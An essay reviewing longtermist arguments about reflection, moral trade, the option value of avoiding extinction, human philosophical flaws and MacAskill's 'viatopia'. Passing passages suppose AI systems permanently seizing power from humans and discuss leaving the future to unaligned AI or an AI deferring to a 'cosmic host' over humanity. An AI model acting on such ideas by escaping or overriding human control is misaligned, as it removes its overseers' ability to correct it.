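Laws already forbid many threats, especially threats of violence. But *Convergence and Compromise* notes that no legal system forbids every threat of this kind, perhaps because nobody can objectively define what counts as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied the problem in depth, and few people have published on it, partly because learning about such threats may make people more likely to try them. If societies could prevent these threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views the essay considers, except those that value resources in proportion to their quantity.

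### MacAskill's estimates

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to around 10 per cent because of some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after examining them more closely. An estimate of 10 per cent could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best future and a nine-in-ten chance of an empty one, or certainty of a future a tenth as good as the best. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, he set aside futures that contain suffering on a vast scale and called this a big caveat.

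These numbers are one person's judgement, and they rose at least fivefold in about three years without any new observations of how people reflect. They do show which consideration changed his estimate. He still thinks widespread agreement is unlikely, and his hope comes mainly from the possibility of deals between people who disagree.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

A later paper, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), makes the lack of motivation look less serious. In it, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with "consensium", the paper's term for something that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. She cares a thousand times more about simulations of herself than about consensium, and not at all about simulations of the others.

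Acting alone, everyone chooses the simulations. If they all agree to create consensium instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by her own standards. With only 500 people, the deal would be worth half as much to each of them as the simulations, so they would refuse it. In this example, the more people share power, the less altruistic each of them needs to be to accept the deal.

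This kind of trade works well when everyone wants as much as possible, which is when dividing the galaxies works badly. A mixed form of life would have to come close to the best on every view, which is hard to arrange for two views and probably impossible for a hundred. People who fund a shared good, however, need only one thing that they all value a little.

But everyone would prefer the others to pay. If the deal required every person to sign, a single refusal would ruin it, and if it required only 90 per cent, each person could hope that the rest would manage without her. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop caring about consensium, so that nobody asked her to contribute. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor were at first optimistic about voluntary contracts, but came to think that the best solution was taxation by a government with broad democratic support. They also discuss the possibility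 that, in a very large universe, someone who pays may have evidence that many similar beings elsewhere are paying too, which would remove the temptation to leave it to others. That would work even for a dictator, but only if she accepted this way of reasoning about decisions.

The case for sharing power is also less general than the example suggests. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. If their descendants behaved the same way, they would not spend more on consensium even if a deal made it a million times cheaper. When selfish wishes can be satisfied, a single ruler may even fund more shared goods than many people who can't coordinate, because satisfying one person's wishes takes fewer resources than satisfying everyone's.

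People also might not choose consensium, the most widely shared good. A nationalist who valued her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would do better to join a billion fellow nationalists in funding that benefit than to join ten billion people from everywhere in funding consensium. People might also agree to fund something worthless, or the cruel punishment of wrongdoers. Even if all humans reached a generous agreement, they might fill the galaxies with happy humans when other kinds of minds could have had better lives with the same resources.

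## Whether later generations would use the choice left to them

Someone who cannot tell whether humanity's future would be good might still want humanity to survive, because later generations could find out. If they learned that settling space would do more harm than good, they could stay at home. But if humanity died out, nobody could bring it back, even if its future would have been good. This option-value argument for preventing human extinction applies to humanity the idea of quasi-option value, which was the reason for leaving the valley undammed until the survey was finished.

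Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve their ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, it could always let itself die out later or, more realistically, become much smaller. Rozendal concluded in a 2019 philosophy thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, that the value of keeping this option open is neither clearly positive nor large.

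The argument plays only a small part in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They focus on the option not to settle space, because nearly all the people and animals who might ever live would live in futures where someone does settle it. To use this option well, later people would have to judge correctly what settlement would be like, care enough to give up what they could gain from it, and coordinate well enough that no group left anyway. They might have to meet a high standard on all three, in which case a little progress would not help. In a model where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07.

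Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely mainly on other arguments. They expect later people to want either what we would want after reflection or things we are neutral about, and only rarely the exact opposite. If humans died out, someone worse might settle the same galaxies. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate.

### Who is in charge when things go badly

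*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, is mostly about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People in a future with that much suffering would probably not want to stop it, or would be unable to coordinate to stop it. If they were willing and able, their world would probably not have become so bad.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a separately shared section of Rozendal's thesis, divides futures by whether people could change course and whether they would want to if things looked bad. The option to change course is useful only if both are true. But people who are wise, powerful and well coordinated have usually made their future good already. The bad futures that worry Rozendal mostly come from people who are powerful but unwise or badly coordinated.

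Suppose 40 per cent of futures would be bad if nobody changed course. Careful people, who would notice the problem and stop, are in charge in 90 per cent of the good futures and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 futures, that gives:

| | Good by default | Bad by default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people in charge | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Others in charge | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

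Careful people are in charge 58 per cent of the time, but they prevent only four of the 40 bad futures, because they are nearly all in futures that did not need correcting. Someone who looked only at the totals might expect them to prevent about 23 (0.58 × 40).

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the same problem with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. They assume an even chance that, after reflection, we would think preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones. They also assume an even chance that the future will belong to good people who share the values we would hold after reflection, rather than to people indifferent to those values.

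| What we would conclude after reflection | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the average of the four cases is −3.75. With it, the average is −1.25, an improvement of 2.5. If indifferent people also stopped whenever settlement was bad, the average would be 25. The option therefore produces less than a tenth of the improvement it would if everyone used it, and the expected value of settlement in this example remains negative.

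*The expected value of the long term future* adds that people who suffer are less likely to have any options. We may not want to give our descendants more choices if they are selfish and benefit from the suffering of powerless beings. If they are altruistic, we have reason to want civilisation to continue whether or not they ever change course.

### Honest mistakes

The result depends heavily on how often careful people are in charge of bad futures, which I set at 10 per cent for the example. If careful people were in charge of half the bad futures, they would prevent 20 bad futures out of 100. This could happen if many bad futures came from honest mistakes. For example, a kind and well-run society might fill a galaxy with digital minds it believed were happy. If better science showed they were suffering, the society would want to stop, and it could at least avoid creating more.

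The objection is much stronger when people lose control or never cared. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise think that the option is worth more to someone who is unsure which moral view is right than to someone who fears that later people will not be altruistic. Later generations may find the right view, but someone who doubts their altruism has no reason to expect them to act on it.

Careful people could also make the opposite mistake of giving up on a good future. If they did this in one of every twenty good futures they controlled, they would lose 2.7 good futures out of 100 while preventing four bad ones. Rozendal points out that a small group able to end humanity for good reasons could do so even when the future looked wonderful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the narrower option of not settling space is very unlikely to do harm overall, because people who stayed home for altruistic reasons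 would hardly do so in exactly the cases where we would want them to settle space.

A different reply, from Anthony DiGiovanni's guide to reducing s-risks (quoted in the EA Forum post), is that survival may not keep the option open for long. If people start to settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their societies could make it very hard to coordinate. A society would wait two million years for an answer from another a million light years away. AI systems could also take power from humans permanently and then cause suffering on a vast scale. To preserve the choice, people would therefore have to prevent extinction, stay in control, and put off the most distant settlement.

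That is a reason to postpone settlement as well as to survive. But a society that made and kept such an agreement would already be unusually careful and well coordinated, so it would probably be among the societies that least need correction.

### Why some people want to reflect now

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers what people should do if their main concern is to prevent bad things, especially suffering. He argues against concentrating on preventing extinction and leaving moral philosophy to later generations, who could decide not to settle space, or to settle it very carefully, if they concluded that preventing suffering matters most. He says this plan would apply suffering-focused ethics only where they are least needed, because thoughtful altruists who were willing to change their minds would already have avoided most of the bad futures.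 He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return by accident, before compassionate people can control them.

Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even after long reflection, there may be suffering left to prevent. Later people may also discover that doing nothing is worse than it now seems, perhaps because of an unsolved problem about infinite worlds. And if many people come to think that creating happiness is very valuable, they will probably create more of it, so the future may be better by that view's standards than it looks to someone still unsure.

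Others doubt that careful reflection by humans would protect what they care about. Tomasik put the probability at about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduced, counting only suffering. A commenter on the EA Forum post said that humans who had reflected might still accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or endorse harsh punishment of outsiders and dissenters. The commenter thought the option-value argument works best when the same person keeps the option and uses it later, whereas humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what the commenter would. For someone with these worries, even the example's figure of four corrected futures may be too high, because the people in charge could be careful and still not consider the future bad.

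Another commenter doubted that a shared period of reflection would ever happen, because civilisations usually follow their immediate interests. If it did happen, someone with bad intentions might take over the process. The commenter concluded that nothing can substitute for reflecting now. Trying to arrange a long reflection would also take time and money away from preventing the worst outcomes. *Research vs non research work to improve the world* similarly defends more research on what would improve the world and what counts as an improvement, and warns that people may underinvest in it.

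This is a good reason to start early even for someone more hopeful about later generations. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that humanity will eventually hold a careful common inquiry. In the other four cases, people will make the largest decisions with whatever moral views they already have. Work done now could improve those views, and would still be useful if the inquiry took place.

But people reflecting now don't know what is good either, which is why others wanted to wait. They may do best to focus on preventing outcomes that nearly every moral view counts as terrible, such as permanent rule by a sadistic dictator. The EA Forum post recommends putting some resources into preventing worst cases in advance, but it explicitly does not recommend raising the risk of extinction.

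Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call a wild guess about this from the standpoint of someone who cares only about reducing bad things. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, in which case later people would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on making the situation of those beings or things less bad. That comes to about 5 per cent of the resources that people devote to helping or harming others. They also assume that people spend 40 times as much on helping as on harming, so about 2.5 per cent would go towards new harm, though nobody has good evidence for any particular ratio. On these figures, survivors would relieve twice as much harm as they deliberately created. The two would be equal at a ratio of 20 to 1, and at 10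 to 1 survivors would create twice as much as they relieved.

### What a small chance of correction is worth

Someone might argue that any chance of correction is worth keeping. Even if later people would correct only four bad futures in 100, correcting those four could prevent more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

To test this, suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction or a bad future that people stop in time is worth 0, and a bad future that nobody corrects is worth −*b*. In the earlier example, survival is worth 0.6 − 0.4*b* without any correction and 0.6 − 0.36*b* with the option. The option is therefore worth 0.04*b*, which is always positive and grows as bad futures get worse.

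However, people keep this option only if they survive, and survival also risks the 36 bad futures that nobody corrects. Survival is better than extinction if *b* is less than about 1.67 with the option, or less than 1.5 without it. In this example, the small chance of correction therefore changes which is better only if a bad future is between 1.5 and 1.67 times as bad as a good one is good. If it is ten times as bad, survival is worth −3 even with the option. If careful people prevented 23 bad futures, the limit on *b* would be about 3.6.

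Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most uncorrected futures would be fairly close to neutral compared with the good ones. They argue that selfish or indifferent people would spend most of their resources on things we do not care about and very little on maximizing suffering, while altruists would deliberately produce as much good as they could. A pessimist can reply that a good life may need many things at once, whereas intense pain is bad by itself, so people could cause great harm without trying to.

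These figures also assume that the galaxies stay empty if humans die out. If *b* is 2, survival with the option is worth −0.12. That is worse than an empty universe but better than one worth −0.5 that someone else has settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that if a hostile AI caused the extinction, it would probably settle space itself.

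## Whether people are fit to do the reflecting

Postponing a decision is useful only if the people who eventually make it think better than the people who put it off. Wei Dai doubts that time alone will bring this about. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. At first he could think of only three ways in which a world with advanced AI might get those answers:

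- People answer the questions themselves and program the answers into the AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program in the method. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.

Others later suggested two more: the long reflection, and AI systems that could obey many different users, some of whom care about philosophy, and protect those users and their share of the universe until the users had found the answers.

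Dai thinks something will probably go wrong whichever route people take, because of human flaws, competition and the difficulty of coordinating. If each of the five routes had an independent one-in-five chance of working, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one worked. His pessimism therefore makes most sense if the routes tend to fail for the same reason. They may well, because each relies on human judgement to recognise a correct answer, a good method, a teacher worth copying or the right moment to stop reflecting.

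One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination and gave an example from physics. Physicists once found what looked like a fatal inconsistency in a whole family of theories, and Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years. One of those theories went on to make the most precise predictions in physics, although nobody has removed the inconsistency. Perhaps people could also shape a good future without resolving every philosophical problem. Dai replied that repeated failure to find an easy approach is evidence that the problem is hard. He accepted that people had a significant chance of getting lucky, but did not want to rely on it. He thought it fairly likely that the work would take at least a hundred years.

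### The flaws that Dai lists

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai lists eight flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with help from AI or with more intelligent people. He leaves out ordinary ignorance, which education could reduce.

People have no workable moral framework, because theories that judge acts by their results, by whether they fulfil duties, or by the character they express all have serious problems. People are also bad at philosophy and long-term planning. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it.

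They are also badly calibrated, meaning their confidence does not match how often they are right. Dai's examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in its early years and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder said he was earning money to do good. Dai thinks both tried to have as much impact as possible while assuming they were competent at philosophy and strategy.

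Other flaws concern motives. Dai thinks morality is in practice a kind of status game, and that in most places people lose status by being careful about strategy or philosophy. Much of what people want, like rank or power, is also positional, so one person can have more only if somebody else has less. People rarely mention these motives when they discuss how to make the future go well.

People are also easy to manipulate through flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality or philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible. They underestimate how flawed they are and how their flaws interact, so they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making sure the right people win the race to build AI.

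Suppose a council of philosophers has a thousand years to decide whether to fill a galaxy with digital minds. If its members win prestige by defending bold theories and lose it by admitting doubt, a longer debate may only produce more elaborate theories. If they are overconfident, they may stop after fifty years. If one faction learns to manipulate the others, a longer debate gives it more chances to do so.

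Overconfidence may be the most dangerous of these flaws, because people who do not know that they reason badly have no reason to compensate by keeping their options open, seeking outside criticism and acting in small steps. In the valley example, waiting was worse than deciding at once only for a government that trusted its reading of the survey too much.

Manipulation may become harder to resist over time. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether they have changed a person's values, while nobody can reliably tell manipulation from helpful argument. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take at least several decades, judging by fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He also fears that a movement founded to solve such problems would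 attract people whose livelihoods and status depended on believing they had good solutions.

Well-meaning AI systems could also corrupt people's values. A system that is unsure what its user wants may have to ask, and some questions may change what the user wants. In the discussion of Dai's 2019 argument, one reader was fairly optimistic about this problem. The reader thought that if people told the system they were worried about having their values corrupted, it could hold back dangerous questions until it had helped them understand the danger.

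Dai answered that companies would probably make AI better at technology than at philosophy, because customers pay for technology. The reader suggested that AI might instead narrow the gap between the two. Animals can do a little of what technology requires but no philosophy, and humans can only just do philosophy, so the reader thought there might be more room for improvement in philosophy. The reader called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Neither had direct evidence about systems that could do original philosophy.

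### Whether the flaws are really flaws

A commenter on the 2026 post rejected Dai's account of morality. The commenter argued that tribes that agreed on rules such as "don't kill members of your own tribe" survived, and that philosophers later tried to fit theories to those rules. On this view, the theories fail because evolution was messy and there was never a correct theory. The commenter accepted that some questions remain, but wanted Dai to list the ones people must answer before they do anything irreversible. Such a list would be useful and could be short, perhaps only "which programs can suffer?" and "do copies count?", but both questions are extremely hard to answer.

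The same commenter thought status might do more good than Dai allows, because it motivates people to work. A culture that gave its highest honours to thinking about thinking might get little done. Another participant mentioned Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition, which makes doing good prestigious. It offers competitive fellowships to students at elite universities who might otherwise go into consulting or finance. Dai was more interested in studying how status and altruism conflict. He conceded that talking openly about status might make people less altruistic, at least for a while.

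Commenters also disputed his example of FTX. One attributed the collapse to fraud and bad incentives, and pointed out that some people are much more competent than others. Another said that nothing would have gone wrong if the founder had followed ordinary rules, so people must already have a workable moral framework. This second argument is good when applied to lying to customers, which nearly every moral tradition forbids, but no tradition has a settled rule about how many minds to create around a distant star.

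The commenter who defended status thought the main obstacle was that people are bad at coordinating on a large scale over a long time, as with climate change. Dai had mentioned this only in a parenthesis. Without coordination, people could neither contain the risks nor correct themselves over a long period, and the commenter considered this more a political problem than a problem of reflection.

This seems right about what has to come first, since wise people who could not enforce an agreement might still lose the galaxies to one unwise group. But coordination could make the other flaws Dai describes more harmful. An overconfident philosophy may ruin only some of a hundred independent societies, while a perfectly coordinated humanity could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

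### Ord's reply and the order of safety and reflection

Ord agreed with much of this. In his replies to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he said that when he wrote *The Precipice* he had not explicitly thought about many of Dai's points beyond the lack of a good moral theory. He was not entirely convinced, and was not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. We can say that a person is bad at chess because others beat her, but we know of no species that is better at philosophy than humans, so it is unclear what the comparison would be.

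Ord is optimistic because of the progress people made over the past three thousand years, even though very few of them were free to think about such questions and those few were often cut off from one another. He thinks that if people removed the traps they could get stuck in and allowed enough time, they "should get there".

Dai's main hope is based on the same history. He thinks it very plausible that competent reflection could eventually answer even questions that now seem meaningless. But he calls the progress mysterious. If nobody knows what caused it, we can't be sure the cause would persist under a new arrangement, such as a world in which most people get their moral advice from AI.

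One commenter attributed moral progress to changed incentives, which gives less reason for hope. The commenter argued that public figures gain more from appearing good now that cameras follow them, and that rich people can do without slaves because they have machines and paid servants. The commenter thought the treatment of farm animals showed how little people's character had changed. If that is true, future progress will depend on whether incentives happen to favor good behavior. This is probably too cynical as a complete account, since some people campaigned against slavery even though they lost a great deal by doing so.

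Ord would still put safety first, which he compares to putting out the current fires and building defences against new ones before starting to think. Dai thinks security can come only after self-correction. Ord expects any later traps to develop slowly. He would not set up a formal process, so he is less worried that a bad initial design would doom the reflection.

How much the order matters depends on how quickly people improve. Suppose that each generation of 25 years has a 5 per cent chance of making an irreversible mistake. The chance of getting through a thousand years without one is then about 13 per cent. But if people correct some of their flaws, so that the risk falls by a tenth with each generation, they have about a 60 per cent chance of never making such a mistake, however long they continue. On these assumptions, people do not have to finish either task before starting the other,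 as long as the risk is fairly low at the start and they improve steadily afterwards.

A trap that a society falls into slowly can still be hard for its members to notice. If children learn ethics from AI advisers, they will later judge those advisers partly by standards that the advisers taught them. After ten generations, the society's values could have changed greatly without anyone noticing an alarming step. People would have a better chance of noticing the change if they could compare themselves with communities that did without the advisers.

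Another commenter proposed an easier target than fixing human nature. Societies learn by trial and error, so people need only keep their errors small and slow enough to survive, and corrections should follow by default. This avoids the question, which a different reader put to Dai, of how anyone would know when humans were safe. It also gives people a practical reason to delay distant settlement, where a mistake would be large and impossible to correct. But trial and error requires some sign that a trial has failed. Hunger tells people that a harvest was poor, but a society may notice nothing wrong when it creates trillions of programs that suffer silently.

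### What happens when experts reflect

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether philosophical training makes moral judgements more reliable. They gave pairs of moral puzzles to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which puzzle came first. In one puzzle, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. People were more likely to treat the two acts as morally equivalent if they saw the footbridge puzzle first. The order affected philosophers about as much as the comparison groups.

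The order of the puzzles also affected which principles philosophers said they accepted, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Philosophers are supposed to use such principles to correct their reactions to particular cases, but here their reactions seem to have influenced their choice of principles. The evidence was mixed, however. Order did not affect philosophers' views on whether harming is worse than failing to help, and among non-philosophers the pattern was the reverse.

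Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, then tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialised in ethics. The researchers told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

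Besides the runaway vehicles, participants read about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. Some chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Saving 200 out of 800 is the same as letting 600 die, yet people generally prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

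Order and wording substantially affected philosophers' judgments, at least as much as they affected the comparison group's. The forced delay did not reduce these effects, and they were no smaller among people who already knew the puzzles, said their opinions had been stable before the experiment, or claimed expertise on exactly these issues. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings.

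Other experiments support this. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgements depended on whether they imagined themselves or someone else performing an act. Non-philosophers showed a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), found that judgements varied with personality even among people with proven expertise in the free will debate. Another study reported that a clean smell affected philosophers' moral judgements, but it deserves less weight because similar experiments have often failed to replicate.

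Training seems to help with some tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention one study in which philosophers did better than others on simple maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments. So philosophers may be good at checking the steps of an argument but no better than anyone else at choosing its starting points. The puzzles may also exaggerate the problem. Both disease programmes save 200 people on average, so many participants may have had no strong preference, and a small influence could change their choice.

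These results support Dai's claim that people do not recognise their own incompetence, at least for judgements about difficult cases. They are less informative about how a whole society would reflect. A society could give the same puzzles to thousands of people, varying the order and wording, and compare the answers. Suppose 70 per cent choose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and 40 per cent when they read about deaths. Someone comparing the two groups would see a gap that no participant could. The comparison would not show which answer was right, and it would detect only influences that someone had thought to test.

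### From a weekend to a thousand years

Fifteen seconds is very little time to reflect. The participants who reported expertise or stable opinions are more relevant, since some of them had presumably thought about the cases for years. But they had done so separately and without trying to remove a known bias.

David Bourget and David Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) covers a longer period, comparing surveys of philosophers from 2009, with 931 respondents, and 2020, with 1,785. The proportion who accepted or leaned towards moral realism rose from 56 to 62 per cent. In 2009, 26 per cent favoured theories based on duties, 24 per cent theories based on results and 18 per cent theories based on character, and in 2020 none of the three had a majority. After eleven more years of work, philosophers had not come to agree much. The second survey also covered more departments, so even the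 modest rise in realism may partly reflect who answered rather than anyone changing their mind.

Ordinary citizens have changed their minds much faster. In September 2019, an experiment called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, reported large shifts that brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, on policy and in how they felt about each other. A follow-up found that participants and the control group still differed a year later in how they voted.

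This is encouraging evidence that good conditions can improve a discussion. But the organisers supplied balanced briefings and trained moderators, and nobody stood to gain vast power by misleading the participants. The issues were also familiar ones on which new information could quickly change a person's mind, unlike the question of whether a varied population of minds is better than a population of copies. The participants' views could also have converged on the same mistake.

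People might also reject what reflection recommended. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Beth Barnes surveyed roughly 1,000 people in the United States. Respondents disagreed strongly about issues such as abortion, and many said they would keep their view even if they changed their mind about a seemingly relevant fact, such as whether a fetus is conscious. Most still liked the idea of settling disputes by some form of reflection, such as a debate between well-intentioned experts or a long period of thought. But people may approve of a procedure because they expect it to agree with them. A woman who considers abortion murder might support a century of expert debate, then reject its conclusion if it went against her.

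Short experiments can show that a bias exists in certain conditions and that a remedy works for a while, but not what happens when the effects accumulate. Many small errors will cancel out if they push people's views in random directions, but not if they all push the same way, perhaps because one kind of argument is more enjoyable to make. After 10,000 equal steps, errors in a constant direction will have moved people's views about a hundred times as far as errors in random directions.

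An experiment also leaves the society around its participants unchanged, whereas over centuries the teachers, the institutions and the standards for judging an argument would all change along with the people. Historians can study such periods, but they have no control group to compare them with.

### What else people could rely on

If people are unfit to reflect, perhaps something other than reflected human values should decide what happens to the galaxies. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss one reason to think so. Natural selection shaped at least some human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors have descendants. If ancestors who cared more about their own children than about strangers' children left more descendants, that preference would have spread whether or not strangers' children matter just as much. Arguments of this type imply that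 people should revise their values drastically. But Dale and Saad say it is not obvious what to give AI systems in place of current human values.

One possibility is to let an AI pursue values of its own. In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI's welfare matters morally, and whether the AI would be a good successor, one that people should be glad to leave in charge. An AI might be able to suffer and deserve kindness, yet want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Christiano thought it was important to find out which AIs, if any, would be good successors, because building one might lead to a good future even if nobody could make AI share human goals.

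Each generation already leaves the future to people whose choices it cannot predict. Someone could argue that leaving it to an AI with humanlike social and moral feelings would be no different. But children inherit almost all of their psychology from their parents without anyone designing it, whereas an AI would have only the feelings its makers gave it, intentionally or not.

Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humanity is probably not alone in existence. The universe may be infinite, or part of a multiverse, and so contain many advanced civilisations. We may be living in a simulation, or there may be a god. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences dominate at the largest scale, and suggests that its members may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Convention.

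If such norms exist, people could have several reasons to respect them. One is prudence, since the host might affect how things go for us. Another is good manners. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a strong passenger should not shut it just because he can. Bostrom also suggests that morality may consist partly of such norms. And if morality is independent of what anyone agrees on, members of the host may know more about it than we do, since they know far more about almost everything else. He sees no reason why a species with our peculiar evolution and troubled history should be an unusually good judge of moral truth.

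He therefore recommends that any superintelligence people build should be a good cosmic citizen, meaning cooperative, modest and willing to defer. It would be better than humans at working out what the norms are. It might still spend some resources on human purposes if the norms allowed each civilisation a share.

We don't know what these norms are, though, and Bostrom's examples show how strange they could be. A civilisation's influence might depend on its population, its energy or how early it arose. If most civilisations lose control of their AI in the same way, the host might consist mainly of those AIs, and might prefer that humanity lose control in that way too. A moral realist has no obvious reason to defer to such a majority. Greater intelligence does not imply better values, as Bostrom acknowledges when he says that a superintelligence might need moral motives to comply for moral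 reasons.

Bostrom's proposal gives reasons both for and against waiting. People could preserve their resources until they heard from the host or came closer to its level of understanding. But he warns that people might become less willing to comply. Someone who doesn't know how powerful she will be has a selfish reason to support fair rules, and may lose it once she learns that she is strong. He also thinks the host would dislike any delay that greatly raised the chance of humanity never building a superintelligence.

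Each of these alternatives still needs human judgement to get started. People would have to decide what counts as a good successor, which AIs meet the standard and whether a superintelligence that claimed to speak for the cosmic host was right. They could ask each candidate about slavery, torture and factory farming, and it would be worth doing so to reject any that approved of torture. But they might also reject an AI because it had discovered a moral truth as foreign to them as abolition was to Aristotle, and they might accept one that had merely learned what they wanted to hear.

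## Keeping society able to choose well without fixing the goal

If we cannot yet tell which values or successors should shape the future, we could try to improve the society that will have to choose between them. MacAskill proposes this in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a halfway stage in which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares people today to a teenager who does not know what she wants from life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

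Ord wants people to reflect before they risk building superintelligence. MacAskill expects companies to build it soon, so he asks in the essay what kind of society should come afterwards. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia, but viatopia doesn't require a separate period of debate. A society that settled a few nearby stars while continuing to trade and argue would also qualify if this led to a near-best future.

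### Neither a blueprint nor a list of repairs

MacAskill argues against utopian planning, which means working out what an ideal society would look like and then aiming for it. He says people have designed utopias since Plato's *Republic*, and later generations have found many of them dystopian. He expects our descendants to think the same of any utopia we design.

The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one by one, without any view of where society should end up. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it protopianism. MacAskill sees much in its favour, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arise at once. For example, people may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down so that society can first become wiser and safer.

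Protopians also want wealth and safety, so a commenter asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions. Suppose a country could end an energy shortage by letting the first company to build solar collectors in space keep every orbit it filled. A protopian government, which takes problems one at a time, might agree. But the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and *How to make the future better* warns that whoever captured that energy could outgrow everyone else without using force. A government aiming for viatopia might instead offer a ten-year lease on the orbits.

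### What a society needs whatever it wants

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological ability, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. All of these would be useful both to people who want a galaxy of identical happy minds and to people who want a varied one.

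People who wanted to torture their enemies could use these goods too, because the goods help a society reach its goals without making the goals any better. MacAskill therefore adds conditions for steering well. Many different futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and collective decisions should help people achieve what they value. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

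The two lists can conflict. Learning to build self-copying probes would advance a society's technology, but it would also make it easier for one group to settle the galaxies before anyone else has decided what to do with them.

MacAskill calls his lists provisional. In the February 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he also told Wiblin that he strongly favours spreading power widely. Some people who worry about existential risk prefer to concentrate power, because they fear that any one of many groups could cause a catastrophe. MacAskill thinks a single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views even after reflecting. He also thinks a ruler would be less likely to reflect well, because people tend to improve their values by dealing with others.

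### Rules that expire

If companies start mining asteroids, or a court has to decide whether a digital mind can own property, somebody will have to make rules before anyone knows which rules are right. *How to make the future better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

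Twenty years may be too long if AI systems do most of the thinking, so lawmakers could measure a law's term in computation instead. Suppose a law expires once the world has done as much computing as it would in 20 years at today's rate. If the amount of computing doubles every year, the law will expire a few months into its fifth year.

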